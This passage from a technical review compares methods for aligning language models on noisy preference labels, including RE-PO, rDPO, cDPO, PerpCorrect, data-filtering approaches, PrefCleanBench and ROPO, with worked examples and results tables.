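| SimPO | 28.3% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 40.1% |

RE-PO improved every combination, but these runs did not measure differences between annotators. The datasets do not record which annotator gave each label, so the experimenters treated all labels as if one person had given them. In that case, RE-PO reduces to the in-likelihood correction with a single learned flip rate.

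The largest gain, 7.0 points for DPO on Mistral-7B, also depends on the starting reliability, which was 0.9. Starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave gains of 2.4 to 2.9 points on the same benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, none of those three values improved on DPO's 12.4%.

Some of the labels that RE-PO rates as unlikely to be correct look wrong. One prompt asked for a document's topic as a single number and nothing else. Both responses gave the correct number, but the labelled winner then added a long series of invented questions and answers. RE-PO estimated a probability of 0.037 that this label was correct.

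On MultiPref, which has labels from 227 real annotators, RE-PO again beat DPO with both base models. The tail of annotators with low estimated reliability appeared at every starting value from 0.80 to 0.99, but the main group of estimates moved closer to 1 as the starting value rose. Under the theorem, the starting value should not matter, so the estimates for typical annotators had not converged, and they are safer to use for ranking annotators than as flip rates.

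### When most labels are wrong

Both methods need labels that are right more often than wrong, at least on the pairs from which the model learns its preferences. Suppose annotators like long answers so much that 60% of labels are wrong whenever the better answer is the shorter one. On those pairs, only 40% of labels name the better answer. At least three explanations fit that figure:

| Explanation | Clean probability for the shorter answer | Flip rate | Labels for the shorter answer |
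|---|---|---|---|
| The shorter answer is better, and annotators are biased | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| People honestly disagree | 0.4 | 0 | 40% |
| The longer answer is better, and annotators make mistakes | 0 | 0.4 | 40% |

The model should learn to prefer the shorter answer in the first case, mildly prefer the longer one in the second, and strongly prefer the longer one in the third. The labels are the same in all three cases, so collecting more from the same annotators would not help distinguish them.

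Some robust losses make the error worse. DPO learns a probability of 0.40 for the shorter answer, which is too low. The sigmoid loss pushes it to zero. With an assumed flip rate of 0.2, rDPO learns 0.33 and cDPO learns 0.44. cDPO is closest to the true probability, but only because it weakens every preference.

Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) found the same order in *One Goal, Many Challenges*. They trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback data in which half of the labels favoured much longer responses. The models' responses averaged 361 tokens with cDPO, 418 with DPO and 472 with rDPO. GPT-4 nevertheless preferred the rDPO model's responses most often. Those responses may have been better in other ways, or GPT-4 may favour longer responses, as the annotators did.

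FA-DPO cannot represent this bias, because its features stay the same when the two responses are swapped. They include the size of the length difference but not which response is longer. A pair whose better answer is shorter therefore gets the same flip rate as an otherwise similar pair whose better answer is longer, although annotators are wrong on 60% of the first kind and perhaps almost never on the second. RE-PO does no better when annotators share the bias, because the model learns the bias from the majority and an annotator who judges by quality then appears unreliable.

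Outside information can break the tie, for example from experts or a judge with different biases. Afzali and colleagues use a small extra dataset for each bias that the developer wants to remove, and call this requirement "natural and necessary". Their method, CNRPO, first trains the model on the extra data with a trigger phrase in each prompt, so that the phrase switches the bias on. During the main training, it checks how strongly the triggered model favours each labelled winner. It then gives less weight to labels that the bias alone would explain and more to labels that go against the bias.

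CNRPO requires the developer to name the bias and find examples of it, but not to know how common it is. A bias that nobody has thought of would get no extra dataset, so CNRPO would leave it in place. In the length test, answers averaged 352 tokens with CNRPO. In another test, the experimenters flipped labels so that 15% of the data favoured the more harmful response. A reward model scored the resulting model's harmfulness at 2.9 with CNRPO and 3.7 with DPO.

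A developer can make an assumption instead of collecting extra data. For example, they might assume that people judge quality in the same way whatever the length of the answers, learn preferences from pairs of answers with similar lengths, and correct the other labels to match. This gives the correct result in the first case in the table, but in the second it overrides people who really do want more detail.

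### Minority taste and unreliable annotators

A low reliability in RE-PO may reflect unusual taste instead of careless work, and repeated updates can make the confusion worse. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer detailed answers and 20% always prefer brief ones. Nobody makes mistakes. The model has learned the 80% preference, and every annotator starts with a reliability of 0.9. Repeating the two steps, and training the model fully each time, gives:

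| Round | Reliability of the 80% | Reliability of the 20% | Model's probability for the detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

Once the minority's reliability falls below one half, the method treats their votes for brevity as evidence in favor of detail. If the two groups agree on half of their pairs, the minority's reliability settles near one half, and their labels lose their influence even on the pairs where they agree with everyone else. A single epoch of training would have a weaker effect in the same direction.

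Cao and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that people have legitimately different preferences, but argue that such disagreement is "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm that has to learn one unified preference. This describes their goal fairly, since a single model without information about its user cannot satisfy both groups. It also means that η_k measures an annotator's closeness to the consensus, not the quality of their work, so a developer who used it to dismiss or retrain annotators would be misreading it. A single shared preference can still be uncertain. A model with a probability of 0.8 for the detailed answer would represent both groups better than one with 0.99.

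Differences in taste probably explain much of the low tail on MultiPref, since Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements there to style and underspecified prompts. In a fifth of the MultiPref cases, annotators disagreed about which of two refusals was better. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* also argues against treating contested pairs like unanimous ones, but it describes the disagreement as inconsistency in the labels.

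Zhang and colleagues propose keeping annotators' disagreement in the reward model by training on every annotator's judgement instead of the majority's, and by predicting a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. A wide distribution indicates that people disagree about the response. Their models distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones better than standard reward models did, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

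An individual judgement may still not reflect a taste at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* distinguishes stable preferences from weak ones that depend on how the question is put, and from answers that people give without having any preference. Asking people about the same pairs twice would separate a settled taste from random clicking, since random answers change about half of the time. The repeated answers can also help to estimate a flip rate.

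## What filtering finds and what it misses

Filtering is simpler than a robust loss because the developer only has to decide whether to keep each pair. But every filter assumes something about where the errors are, and that assumption depends on the information it uses.

| Information used | What the filter removes | Assumption about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated quality gap between the responses | Close pairs, whatever their labels | Errors are concentrated on close pairs |
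| The label and the verdict of an outside judge or reward model | Labels that the judge contradicts | The judge is fairly accurate and does not share the annotators' mistakes |
| The label and the prediction of a model trained on the same data | Labels that go against the general pattern of the dataset | Wrong labels are a minority and follow no pattern of their own |

### Filtering by the quality gap

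Gao and colleagues tested a gap filter under unusually favourable conditions. They fine-tuned T5-Large, the 770-million-parameter model mentioned earlier, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For each prompt they sampled eight responses and grouped them into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model served as the gold reward model, and any label that disagreed with its scores counted as noisy. They produced noisy labels in three ways:

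- **Random noise** reverses each label with a fixed probability, which gives uniform flips.
- **Stochastic noise** picks the better response with probability σ(reward gap/γ), which is Bradley-Terry randomness with an adjustable γ.
- **Gaussian noise** adds a random error to each response's score and prefers the higher result, much as an imperfect reward model would.

Gaussian noise did about as much harm as the other two types at equal rates. With all three, performance dropped a little when noise was below 30% and steeply when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the model beat its starting point on more than half of the prompts, but training on completely random labels made the model worse.

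Stronger regularisation, through a higher β or more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), did not help. Raising β did not reduce the damage and sometimes made it worse on summaries, and more dropout clearly hurt. The β result makes sense for uniform flips, because they already keep the model too close to its reference and a higher β holds it closer.

The filter kept a pair only if the gold model's confidence, σ(reward gap), exceeded a threshold. Each increase of 0.1 in the threshold removed almost 20% of the data. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the pairs but improved the win rate at every rate of stochastic and Gaussian noise on both tasks. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and lowered the win rate everywhere.

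This filter suits stochastic noise because the noise falls mostly on close pairs. On summaries, where a γ of 0.9 gave 20% noise, a pair with equal scores gets a noisy label half the time, and a pair just above the 0.8 threshold gets one 18% of the time.

With random noise, no threshold helped, because the filter ignored the labels. It must have measured confidence in whichever response the gold model preferred, although the printed formula refers to a preferred and a rejected response, which could mean the labelled winner and loser. Gao and colleagues state that a threshold of 0.5 removes nothing. If the formula used the labels, every noisy label would have a confidence below 0.5, and that threshold would remove them all. They also found that filtering left the noise rate under random flips unchanged at every threshold.

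The conclusion that filtering does not help against random noise therefore applies only to filters that ignore the label. A filter that compared each label with the gold model's preference would have removed every flip. The random-noise runs are still a useful control, because filtering removed just as many close pairs from them without improving the results. This suggests that the gains under the other two kinds of noise probably came from cleaner labels and not from clear-cut pairs being better training data. A developer would probably see smaller gains, because here the same gold model defined the noise, measured the gaps and scored the final responses.

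### Checking labels against an outside judge

*Skywork-Reward-V2* filtered tens of millions of preference pairs by checking their labels. It trained a gold reward model on the pairs that people had verified. A pair was kept only if its label agreed with this model and with either a panel of language-model judges or the project's best current reward model. About 5 million pairs passed. The project also experimented with reversing the labels of the rejected pairs and adding those pairs back.

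Outside judges disagree with many preference labels. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a language-model judge matched 68% of the human labels in data from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. People agree no more often than this on some datasets; Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. The share of labels counted as wrong also depends on the method used to check them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* counts 6.1% of UltraFeedback pairs as noisy, while *PLC-DPO*'s independent reward model disagreed with the labels on 22.9%.

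Whether a judge that agrees with 68% of the annotations improves a dataset depends on how often the judge and the annotators are each wrong. If every pair has one right answer and the judge errs at random, independently of the annotators, several combinations of flip rate and judge accuracy give 68% agreement. The last three columns use the factor (1 − 2ε)² from the rDPO guarantee to show how many clean labels 100 of the original pairs are equivalent to.

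| Flip rate | Judge's accuracy | Contradicted labels that are flipped | Keep all | Drop contradicted | Relabel contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.5% | 23% | 64 | 57 | 20 |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 36 | 53 | 36 |
| 30% | 95% | 89% | 16 | 62 | 81 |

When the flip rate is 10%, dropping the contradicted pairs lowers it to 4%, but the harm from losing data outweighs the benefit of cleaner labels. When the flip rate is 20%, dropping them is worthwhile even though half of the dropped labels were correct. Relabelling every contradicted pair is equivalent to using the judge's labels throughout, so it helps only if the judge is more accurate than the annotators. The agreement figure is the same in every row, so the developer needs other evidence, such as a sample checked by experts, to choose between the three options.

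### PerpCorrect

*Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PerpCorrect, a method that relabels suspect pairs instead of removing them. It uses a small set of trusted labels to build its own judge and scores each pair by PPLDiff, the log-perplexity of the labelled winner minus that of the loser. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, so a high PPLDiff means the labelled winner is the less likely text under the model.

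An ordinary language model's PPLDiff contains little information about preferences. Across 14 models, the average was slightly negative on Anthropic's dialogue data but slightly positive on SHP, a dataset of Reddit preferences. PerpCorrect therefore starts by training a surrogate model:

1. Train a copy of the language model with DPO on about 50 pairs with clean labels.
2. Calculate PPLDiff for every noisy training pair and fit two bell curves to the results, with equal widths and opposite means. Reversing a label reverses the sign of PPLDiff, so uniform flips make the flipped pairs a mirror image of the correct ones. The relative size of the two curves gives an estimate of the flip rate.
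3. Select the most extreme pairs at both ends, reverse the labels at the suspicious end, and train the surrogate again on these pairs and the clean ones. The number of extreme pairs grows over the rounds, in steps of 2% of the dataset.
4. Choose the round in which the two curves overlap least, and reverse every label whose PPLDiff lies beyond the point where the curves cross.

The printed algorithm reverses labels on the wrong side of the crossing point, but the definition of PPLDiff makes the intention clear. If the curves have means of −m and m and a standard deviation of s, they cross at

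(s²/2m) × log[(1 − ε)/ε].

With a flip rate ε of 0.2 and m = s = 1, the crossing point is 0.69. Reversing the labels beyond it would lower the share of wrong labels from 20% to 11%. If further training doubled the distance between the curves, the share would fall to 1.7%.

Kong and colleagues tested the method on Golden HH, the easy version of Anthropic's dialogue data, with uniform label flips. The table gives Llama-2-7B's reward accuracy, roughly the percentage of test pairs it ranked correctly.

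| Method | 10% flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.5 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 53.2 |
| cDPO | 96.0 | 90.9 | 83.2 | 65.6 |
| rDPO | 96.7 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 90.5 |
| PerpCorrect with DPO | 97.5 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| PerpCorrect with cDPO | 98.1 | 97.3 | 95.0 | 88.4 |
| PerpCorrect with rDPO | 96.0 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

After relabelling, plain DPO did about as well as rDPO because there was little noise left to correct. PerpCorrect's advantage was larger on OASST1, a harder set of human-written conversations. With 40% of the labels flipped, the smaller model phi-2 reached 68.5% with PerpCorrect, 52.4% with DPO and 45.2% with rDPO.

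These results depend on having enough clean pairs. With 40% flips on Golden HH, accuracy was 81.4% with 10 clean pairs, 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200. Fifty pairs take little work to check, but people would need to agree on the right answers, which is harder on ordinary preference data than on Golden HH. PerpCorrect also doubled the total running time, from about 12 hours to 24. If flips are more common on some kinds of pair, the flipped pairs no longer mirror the correct ones, so the estimated flip rate and the crossing point may both be wrong.

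### Checking a dataset against itself

Self-curation filters a dataset without needing clean labels. In *Preference Consistency Matters*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2025) train a proxy reward model on the whole dataset, score both responses in each pair, and drop the pair if the proxy scores the rejected response higher. They report improvements of up to 33% across several training methods and proxies. ROPO applies a similar check during training by removing high-loss pairs.

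Samsung SDS's summary of its own research, *A Preference Mismatch Is the Reason*, adds that the proxy contradicted from under 10% to over 30% of the labels, depending on the dataset. Filtering also improved results with cDPO and rDPO, so these losses had not already removed the harm caused by the contradicted pairs. The default threshold of zero removes only contradicted labels. Raising it slightly also removed close pairs, which improved performance further.

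On UltraFeedback, a model trained on consistent pairs gave the better response nearly twice as often as one trained on the same number of inconsistent pairs. Reversing the inconsistent labels barely changed response quality. It should have helped a lot if most of the labels were wrong and done clear harm if most were right, so the labels were probably close to random. Samsung SDS calls such pairs "better-not-to-learn" data.

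Reversing labels did help on other datasets. Wang and colleagues improved their reward model by relabelling the weakest fifth of the HH-RLHF pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed the labels that the model contradicted, which were 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in a set of Reddit summaries. DPO models trained on the corrected labels improved more on both datasets. Reversing may have helped because people labelled these datasets, whereas GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and crowd workers may make more outright mistakes.

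GPT-4's relabelling of Wang and colleagues' data showed that only the strongly contradicted labels are mostly wrong. In one pair with almost no preference strength, a user asked for help with a running routine, and both responses asked what kind of running or programme the user wanted. It seems sensible to flip only the strongly contradicted labels and drop the pairs whose labels are weakly contradicted.

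Like RE-PO, a proxy trained on the same data misses wrong labels it has memorised and any bias that most annotators share. A good outside judge avoids both problems.

### The same pair can have different value for different models

These filters are meant to identify good pairs once, for training any model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that a pair's value also depends on the model being trained. They measure this value with an influence function, which estimates how training on one pair would change the loss on a held-out set. In simplified form, it is the dot product of the pair's gradient and the average held-out gradient. A positive product means a training step on the pair should also lower the held-out loss.

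They scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs for two small models, then continued training on the lowest, middle or highest third:

- **Lowest influence.** The held-out loss rose, and the average margin on held-out pairs became negative.
- **Highest influence.** The held-out loss fell at first but later rose. The average margin kept growing, which suggests that a few pairs gained very large margins while many others got worse.
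- **Middle influence.** The held-out loss fell steadily and the margin grew.

Zhang and colleagues keep the pairs with middling scores because the held-out labels are imperfect too, so a very high score may only reflect those imperfections. Calculating exact scores for the 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours with a 1-billion-parameter model, while their practical method, LossDiff-IRM, took 5 minutes. It calculates the model's margin on each pair and how much lower the loss is for a copy trained on the held-out set, then keeps the pairs in the middle range on both measures.

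The table shows win rates against each model before preference training, on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. All the filters kept 64% of the pairs.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random selection | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Largest GPT-4 score gaps | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| External reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| LossDiff-IRM | 87.1% | 71.5% |

Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores helped Llama but not Qwen. On another benchmark, which has only 80 prompts, it raised Llama's win rate from 73.8% to 80.3% and lowered Qwen's from 62.1% to 52.2%. The pairs LossDiff-IRM selected for different models also overlapped more when the models were from the same family. This supports the claim that a pair's value depends on the model, but training each model on the pairs selected for another would test the claim more directly.

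LossDiff-IRM needs a much larger held-out set than PerpCorrect (12,227 pairs in these tests), but the labels do not have to be clean. With 40% of the held-out labels flipped, Llama's win rate was 80.4%, above the result from training on all pairs. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also reports promising results for reward models, on a single small dataset. Its gradient-similarity shortcut was better at finding helpful pairs but possibly worse at finding harmful ones, a drawback for a filter meant to remove errors.

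### Lost data and hard cases

The pairs that a filter discards can still be useful. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama only on the pairs that LossDiff-IRM had dropped, the model beat its starting point on 61.2% of AlpacaEval prompts. However, adding the dropped pairs to the selected ones made the result worse.

The effect of losing data depends on the model. Qwen had a win rate of 67.8% when trained on the 12,227 held-out pairs alone, higher than the 63.9% it reached with the 48,908 ordinary training pairs. Llama did better with the larger set, at 78.4% compared with 73.3%. For both models, performance eventually fell as the filter became stricter.

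Filtering is most likely to remove difficult pairs, and researchers disagree about their value. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping only the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins under an already trained model, which is nearly the opposite of gap filtering. They report that training on these pairs beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases, across four datasets and both reward-model and DPO training.

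They argue that DPO's gradient weight is larger on pairs the model has not yet separated. They assume that margins are positive when the labels are sound, but their ranking puts the pairs with the most negative margins first, and these are the most likely to have flipped labels. The method therefore seems best suited to data that is already fairly clean. In contrast, *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that training on overly difficult UltraFeedback pairs, identified by their high validation loss, lowered win rate by 9.4% across four starting models.

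The two results may differ because the studies measured difficulty with different models. Qi and colleagues use a separate model already trained on preferences and expect the selected pairs to suit any model trained later. A pair whose responses a strong model scores almost equally may contain a useful fine distinction, while a pair that a weaker model gets badly wrong may be mislabelled or beyond its ability. The disagreement is a reason to test a filter on the model that will be trained on the data.

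### How a judge's bias enters the data

A filter can introduce a bias even when every original label is correct. Suppose the longer response is better in half of the pairs, and the judge picks the better response 90% of the time when it is longer but only 60% of the time when it is shorter. Out of 100 pairs, the filter keeps 45 in which the longer response wins and 30 in which the shorter one does. The longer response wins in 60% of the remaining pairs, and a model trained on them can learn that length itself is desirable. Relabelling the misjudged pairs instead of dropping them would raise this share to 65%, because 20 labels would switch to the longer response and only 5 to the shorter one.

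Requiring two judges to agree, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, removes more of the errors they make independently but strengthens any bias they share. If both judges in the example have the same accuracies and otherwise err independently, the longer response wins in 69% of the remaining pairs. A developer can detect this shift by comparing the lengths of the winning responses before and after filtering. But the same shift would appear if annotators had wrongly favoured short answers and the judges had corrected them, so someone still has to read a sample of the removed pairs.

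## Robust losses and filtering compared on the same data

A filter loses the correct labels that it removes by mistake. A robust loss keeps every pair, but the wrong labels still add noise to training. The data-cost factor in the rDPO guarantee from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues puts both costs in the same unit. If R labels are right and W are wrong, together they are worth about

(R − W)²/(R + W)

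clean labels. Suppose that 20 of every 100 labels are flipped. The table shows what the 100 labels are worth if rDPO trains on whatever the filter leaves, with its flip rate reset to match.

| Treatment | Labels left | Flip rate | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 20% | 36 |
| Perfect filter | 80 | 0% | 80 |
| Filter removes 70% of wrong and 10% of right labels | 78 | 7.7% | 56 |
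| Filter removes 30% of wrong and 12% of right labels | 84 | 16.6% | 38 |
| Filter removes 30% of both | 70 | 20% | 25 |

A filter that removes correct and wrong labels at the same rate does harm, because it only shrinks the dataset. A filter that removes 30% of wrong labels and 12% of correct ones, which is roughly how accurate RW-DPO's flags were on a real language model, gains almost nothing. By this formula, a filter is sure to help if more than (1 + 2ε)/4 of the labels it removes are wrong. At a flip rate ε of 0.2, that threshold is 35%, so a filter can help even when most of the labels it removes are correct.

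Relabelling can do better than removing labels, since a perfect tool would make all 100 labels clean, but the tool's mistakes do more harm. The filter that catches 70% of wrong labels flags 14 wrong ones and 8 right ones. Reversing those 22 labels leaves 14 errors and a worth of 52, compared with 56 for removing them.

The formula scales a bound and does not predict win rates. It assumes that all pairs are equally informative and that the filter's mistakes are random. In practice, the flipped labels that remain after filtering are probably on pairs that the judge also gets wrong, so they are no longer uniformly distributed. The flip rate used in rDPO also has to be lowered after filtering, or it will be an overestimate.

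In the worst case, no loss that uses only the labels can avoid the harm from flipped labels. Filtering can have an advantage because it can use an outside judge, which adds information that the labels do not contain.

### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduced PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. The benchmark uses Anthropic's dialogue data, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, which range from about 8,700 to 160,800 training pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF contains prompts about 19 kinds of harm, with labels from people and AI. Yeh and Li did not flip any labels themselves, so the benchmark tests cleaning on the errors already in the data.

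For each cleaned dataset, Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned on the preferred responses and then trained with DPO for one epoch. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained models' responses. GPT-4o also compared their responses to 200 test prompts with those of a model trained on the raw data.

The methods use eight ways of choosing which pairs to remove, and five of these also have a version that reverses the labels instead. The table shows on how many of the four datasets each version gave a higher average reward than the raw data.

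| Basis for choosing pairs | Removal | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores the labelled loser higher | 3 | 0 |
| Smallest reward gaps, from eight models trained on the same data | 3 | 1 |
| All six outside reward models reject the label | 1 | 1 |
| More than half of the six reject the label | 4 | 1 |
| Gap in how much the prompt helps to predict each response | 2 | 0 |
| How much the prompt helps to predict the preferred response | 0 | – |
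| Complexity of the prompt | 3 | – |
| Diversity of the prompts | 3 | – |

Cleaning raised the average reward in only 22 of 52 cases. Removal by majority vote was the only method that helped on every dataset. UltraFeedback was the hardest to improve. Only three of the 13 methods raised its average reward, and one of those gains was just 0.005.

Cleaning looks much better in GPT-4o's comparisons, where the cleaned data scored above 50% in 45 of the 52 cases, but Yeh and Li report a "win-tie rate", which counts ties as successes. Two identical models would score above 50% whenever the judge called some ties. On PKU-SafeRLHF, relabelling by majority vote cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.18 but still had a win-tie rate of 55%. The average rewards are therefore more informative here, although they depend on what one reward model scores highly.

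Some of the rewards are also hard to explain. The majority filter removes every pair that the unanimous filter removes, plus others. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the unanimous filter lowered the reward to 3.27, while the majority filter raised it to 8.48. Two other reward models gave the same order, so the scoring is probably not the cause. Training on this dataset may be unstable, and the tables give one score per setting without error bars.

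### Why removal beat relabelling

Five of the selection rules have both a removal and a relabelling version, which gives 20 direct comparisons across the four datasets. Removal gave a higher reward than relabelling in 16 of them. This goes against the argument in *PLC-DPO* that discarding suspicious pairs wastes signals that relabelling could recover.

Yeh and Li looked for the reason by reading 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts. Some only greeted the model, and others asked for a list of product descriptions without supplying any product data. The responses were generic or contained made-up details, so the model would have learned little from either label. Some flagged labels were also correct, and reversing them created new errors.

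On Anthropic's data, GPT-4o and the committee disagreed mostly about pairs whose responses were similar in quality. If both responses encourage something harmful, a single judge still has to pick one, and about half the time it picks the labelled winner, so the pair stays. The committee's six reward models are more likely to split their votes, so the committee is more likely to remove the pair.

When both responses are bad, the label may correctly mark one as slightly better, but the pair is still poor training data. A flip rate does not describe this problem. rDPO would correct the label for possible flips and then train on the pair with more weight than DPO does.

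The two prompt-based filters show that cleaning can help for reasons other than correcting labels. They select about 6,000 prompts without using the responses. For Anthropic's dialogue data, that is under 4% of the dataset, yet the average reward rose from 6.00 to 6.72 when the filter kept complex prompts and to 6.77 when it kept diverse ones. Better prompts may explain the gain, but so may shorter training, since one epoch falls from about 2,500 steps to 94 at the batch size used. None of the 13 methods removes pairs at random, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

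### How much to remove

Two of the filters need a developer to set the share of data to remove. Yeh and Li tried 10, 20, 30 and 40% and concluded that the best share is between 20 and 30%, in line with estimates of the noise in Anthropic's data.

Their rewards support this only loosely. For the filter based on reward gaps, the best share was 30% on Anthropic's data, 10% on UltraFeedback, 20% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 40% on HelpSteer2. On UltraFeedback, every share gave a lower reward than no filtering. For the filter based on how much the prompt helps predict each response, the best share was 10% on three datasets and 30% on HelpSteer2. The win-tie rates fit the stated range better, since the best share was 20 or 30% in five of eight cases.

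The main results use whichever share performed best on the evaluation itself. This makes both filters look better than they would in practice, because a developer would have to choose the share in advance. The majority vote does not require this choice.

### DPO and rDPO on raw and filtered data

Yeh and Li also trained Llama-3-8B with seven other losses, including rDPO, to test whether cleaned data helps regardless of the loss. The results also allow a direct comparison between filtering and a noise-robust loss. The table gives average rewards, with removal by majority vote as the filter.

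| Dataset | DPO, raw | DPO, filtered | rDPO, raw | rDPO, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | 6.00 | 7.29 | 4.24 | 5.39 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 3.66 | 3.79 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 4.90 | 6.04 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.81 | 6.16 |

Filtering improved both DPO and rDPO on every dataset. rDPO always scored below DPO, even when rDPO was trained on filtered data and DPO on raw data. On the raw Anthropic and HelpSteer2 data, rDPO had the lowest reward of all eight losses.

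Filtering also raised rDPO's reward by nearly as much as DPO's on three of the four datasets. If rDPO had already dealt with the harm from bad pairs, filtering should have helped it less. Across all eight losses, the majority vote raised the reward in 30 of 32 cases. The exceptions were CPO on HelpSteer2 and KTO (which trains on single responses labeled good or bad) on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The comparison is less fair to rDPO than it looks. The appendix gives a learning rate and a β but no flip rate. A flip rate of zero, the default in TRL, would make rDPO the same loss as DPO, so the two should have scored about the same. Either the rDPO runs used an unreported positive rate, or identical training runs can differ by more than a point. A single rate could not suit both the filtered and unfiltered data, because successful filtering lowers the share of flipped labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues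 had found rDPO ahead of DPO on the same Anthropic data, using a different model and a tuned flip rate.

Each model's initial fine-tuning also used the preferred responses from the cleaned data, so removing bad pairs improved both the starting point and the preference training. A robust preference loss can affect only the preference training. The similar gains for DPO and rDPO could come largely from the better starting point. Beginning every run from the same fine-tuned model would have shown whether they did.

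A further concern is that six reward models, all from the top of the public leaderboard RewardBench, chose the data and a seventh scored the results. If the six share a stylistic bias with the seventh, filtering would raise the score without making responses better. The evidence on this is mixed. In a check on 50 Anthropic prompts, human judgements agreed well with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o preferred the model trained on the majority-vote data. But another scoring model, from the same family as one of the six, rated the model trained on raw UltraFeedback above all 13 trained on cleaned versions.

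The filter's benefit also depended on the dataset. With DPO, it raised the reward by at least 0.66 for all five base models on both Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the change ranged from −0.31 to +0.33 and was negative in five of ten cases. The two datasets with large gains contain many harmful requests, for which both responses in a pair are most likely to be bad.

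### ROPO's benchmark with added flips

rDPO does better when the experimenters add flips. Liang and colleagues compared it with DPO on UltraFeedback, on Alpaca Comparison (responses to instructions, scored by GPT-4) and on Reddit summaries. They searched for the best flip rate separately for each dataset and noise level, apparently from 0.1 to 0.4. The table shows rDPO's win rate minus DPO's, in percentage points.

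| Model and data | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | −3.6 | −1.7 | +0.6 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | −1.4 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | −0.6 | −2.4 | +3.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | −2.7 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | −1.3 | +4.1 | +5.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | −2.0 | +6.6 | +10.8 |

rDPO trailed DPO in all six comparisons without added flips and led in all six with 40% flips. This is consistent with PrefCleanBench, where nobody added flips and rDPO also trailed. A correction of at least 0.1 may simply be too large for the original labels, and an overestimate exaggerates clear preferences. One of the differences is less reliable than the others, since the score for DPO on Mistral-7B and unaltered UltraFeedback comes from a model that another team had published.

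ROPO, which combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering and resampled responses, had the highest win rate in all 18 conditions. With 40% of the labels flipped on UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B scored 87.7% with ROPO, 83.2% with rDPO, 82.7% with DPO and 58.9% with cDPO. The cDPO score may not be a fair test, because the formula in the appendix puts the larger weight on the reversed label, which would train the model towards the response that annotators rejected. Most of the other cDPO scores are close to DPO's, so this may be only a misprint in the formula, but the code could contain the same error.

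ROPO's lead was largest on summaries, and wrong labels cannot easily explain all of it. After one epoch without added flips, Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 74% with ROPO and 49% with DPO. When trained on flipped labels, ROPO kept improving, while DPO generally got worse after the first epoch. With 20% flips, ROPO's win rate rose from 58.4% after one epoch to 78.0% after three, while DPO's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%.

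### Separating ROPO's loss from its filter

Liang and colleagues added ROPO's components one at a time when training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. This is one of the few tests that compare a robust loss with a filter on the same flipped labels.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60% | 86.21% | 82.67% |
| ROPO's loss | 89.19% | 87.58% | 86.34% |
| Loss and filtering | 89.44% | 88.20% | 88.07% |
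| Loss, filtering and new responses | 91.06% | 88.63% | 87.70% |

Changing the loss helped more than filtering when label flips were added, although the paper calls filtering the most effective part of the method. With 40% flips, changing the loss added 3.7 points and filtering added another 1.7. With 20% flips, the gains were 1.4 and 0.6. Without added flips, changing the loss reduced the win rate by 1.4 points, filtering recovered 0.2, and most of the final improvement came from the new responses.

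The evaluation used 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of prompts alone. The improvement from the robust loss with 40% of the labels flipped is probably real, but the improvement from filtering could be due to chance.

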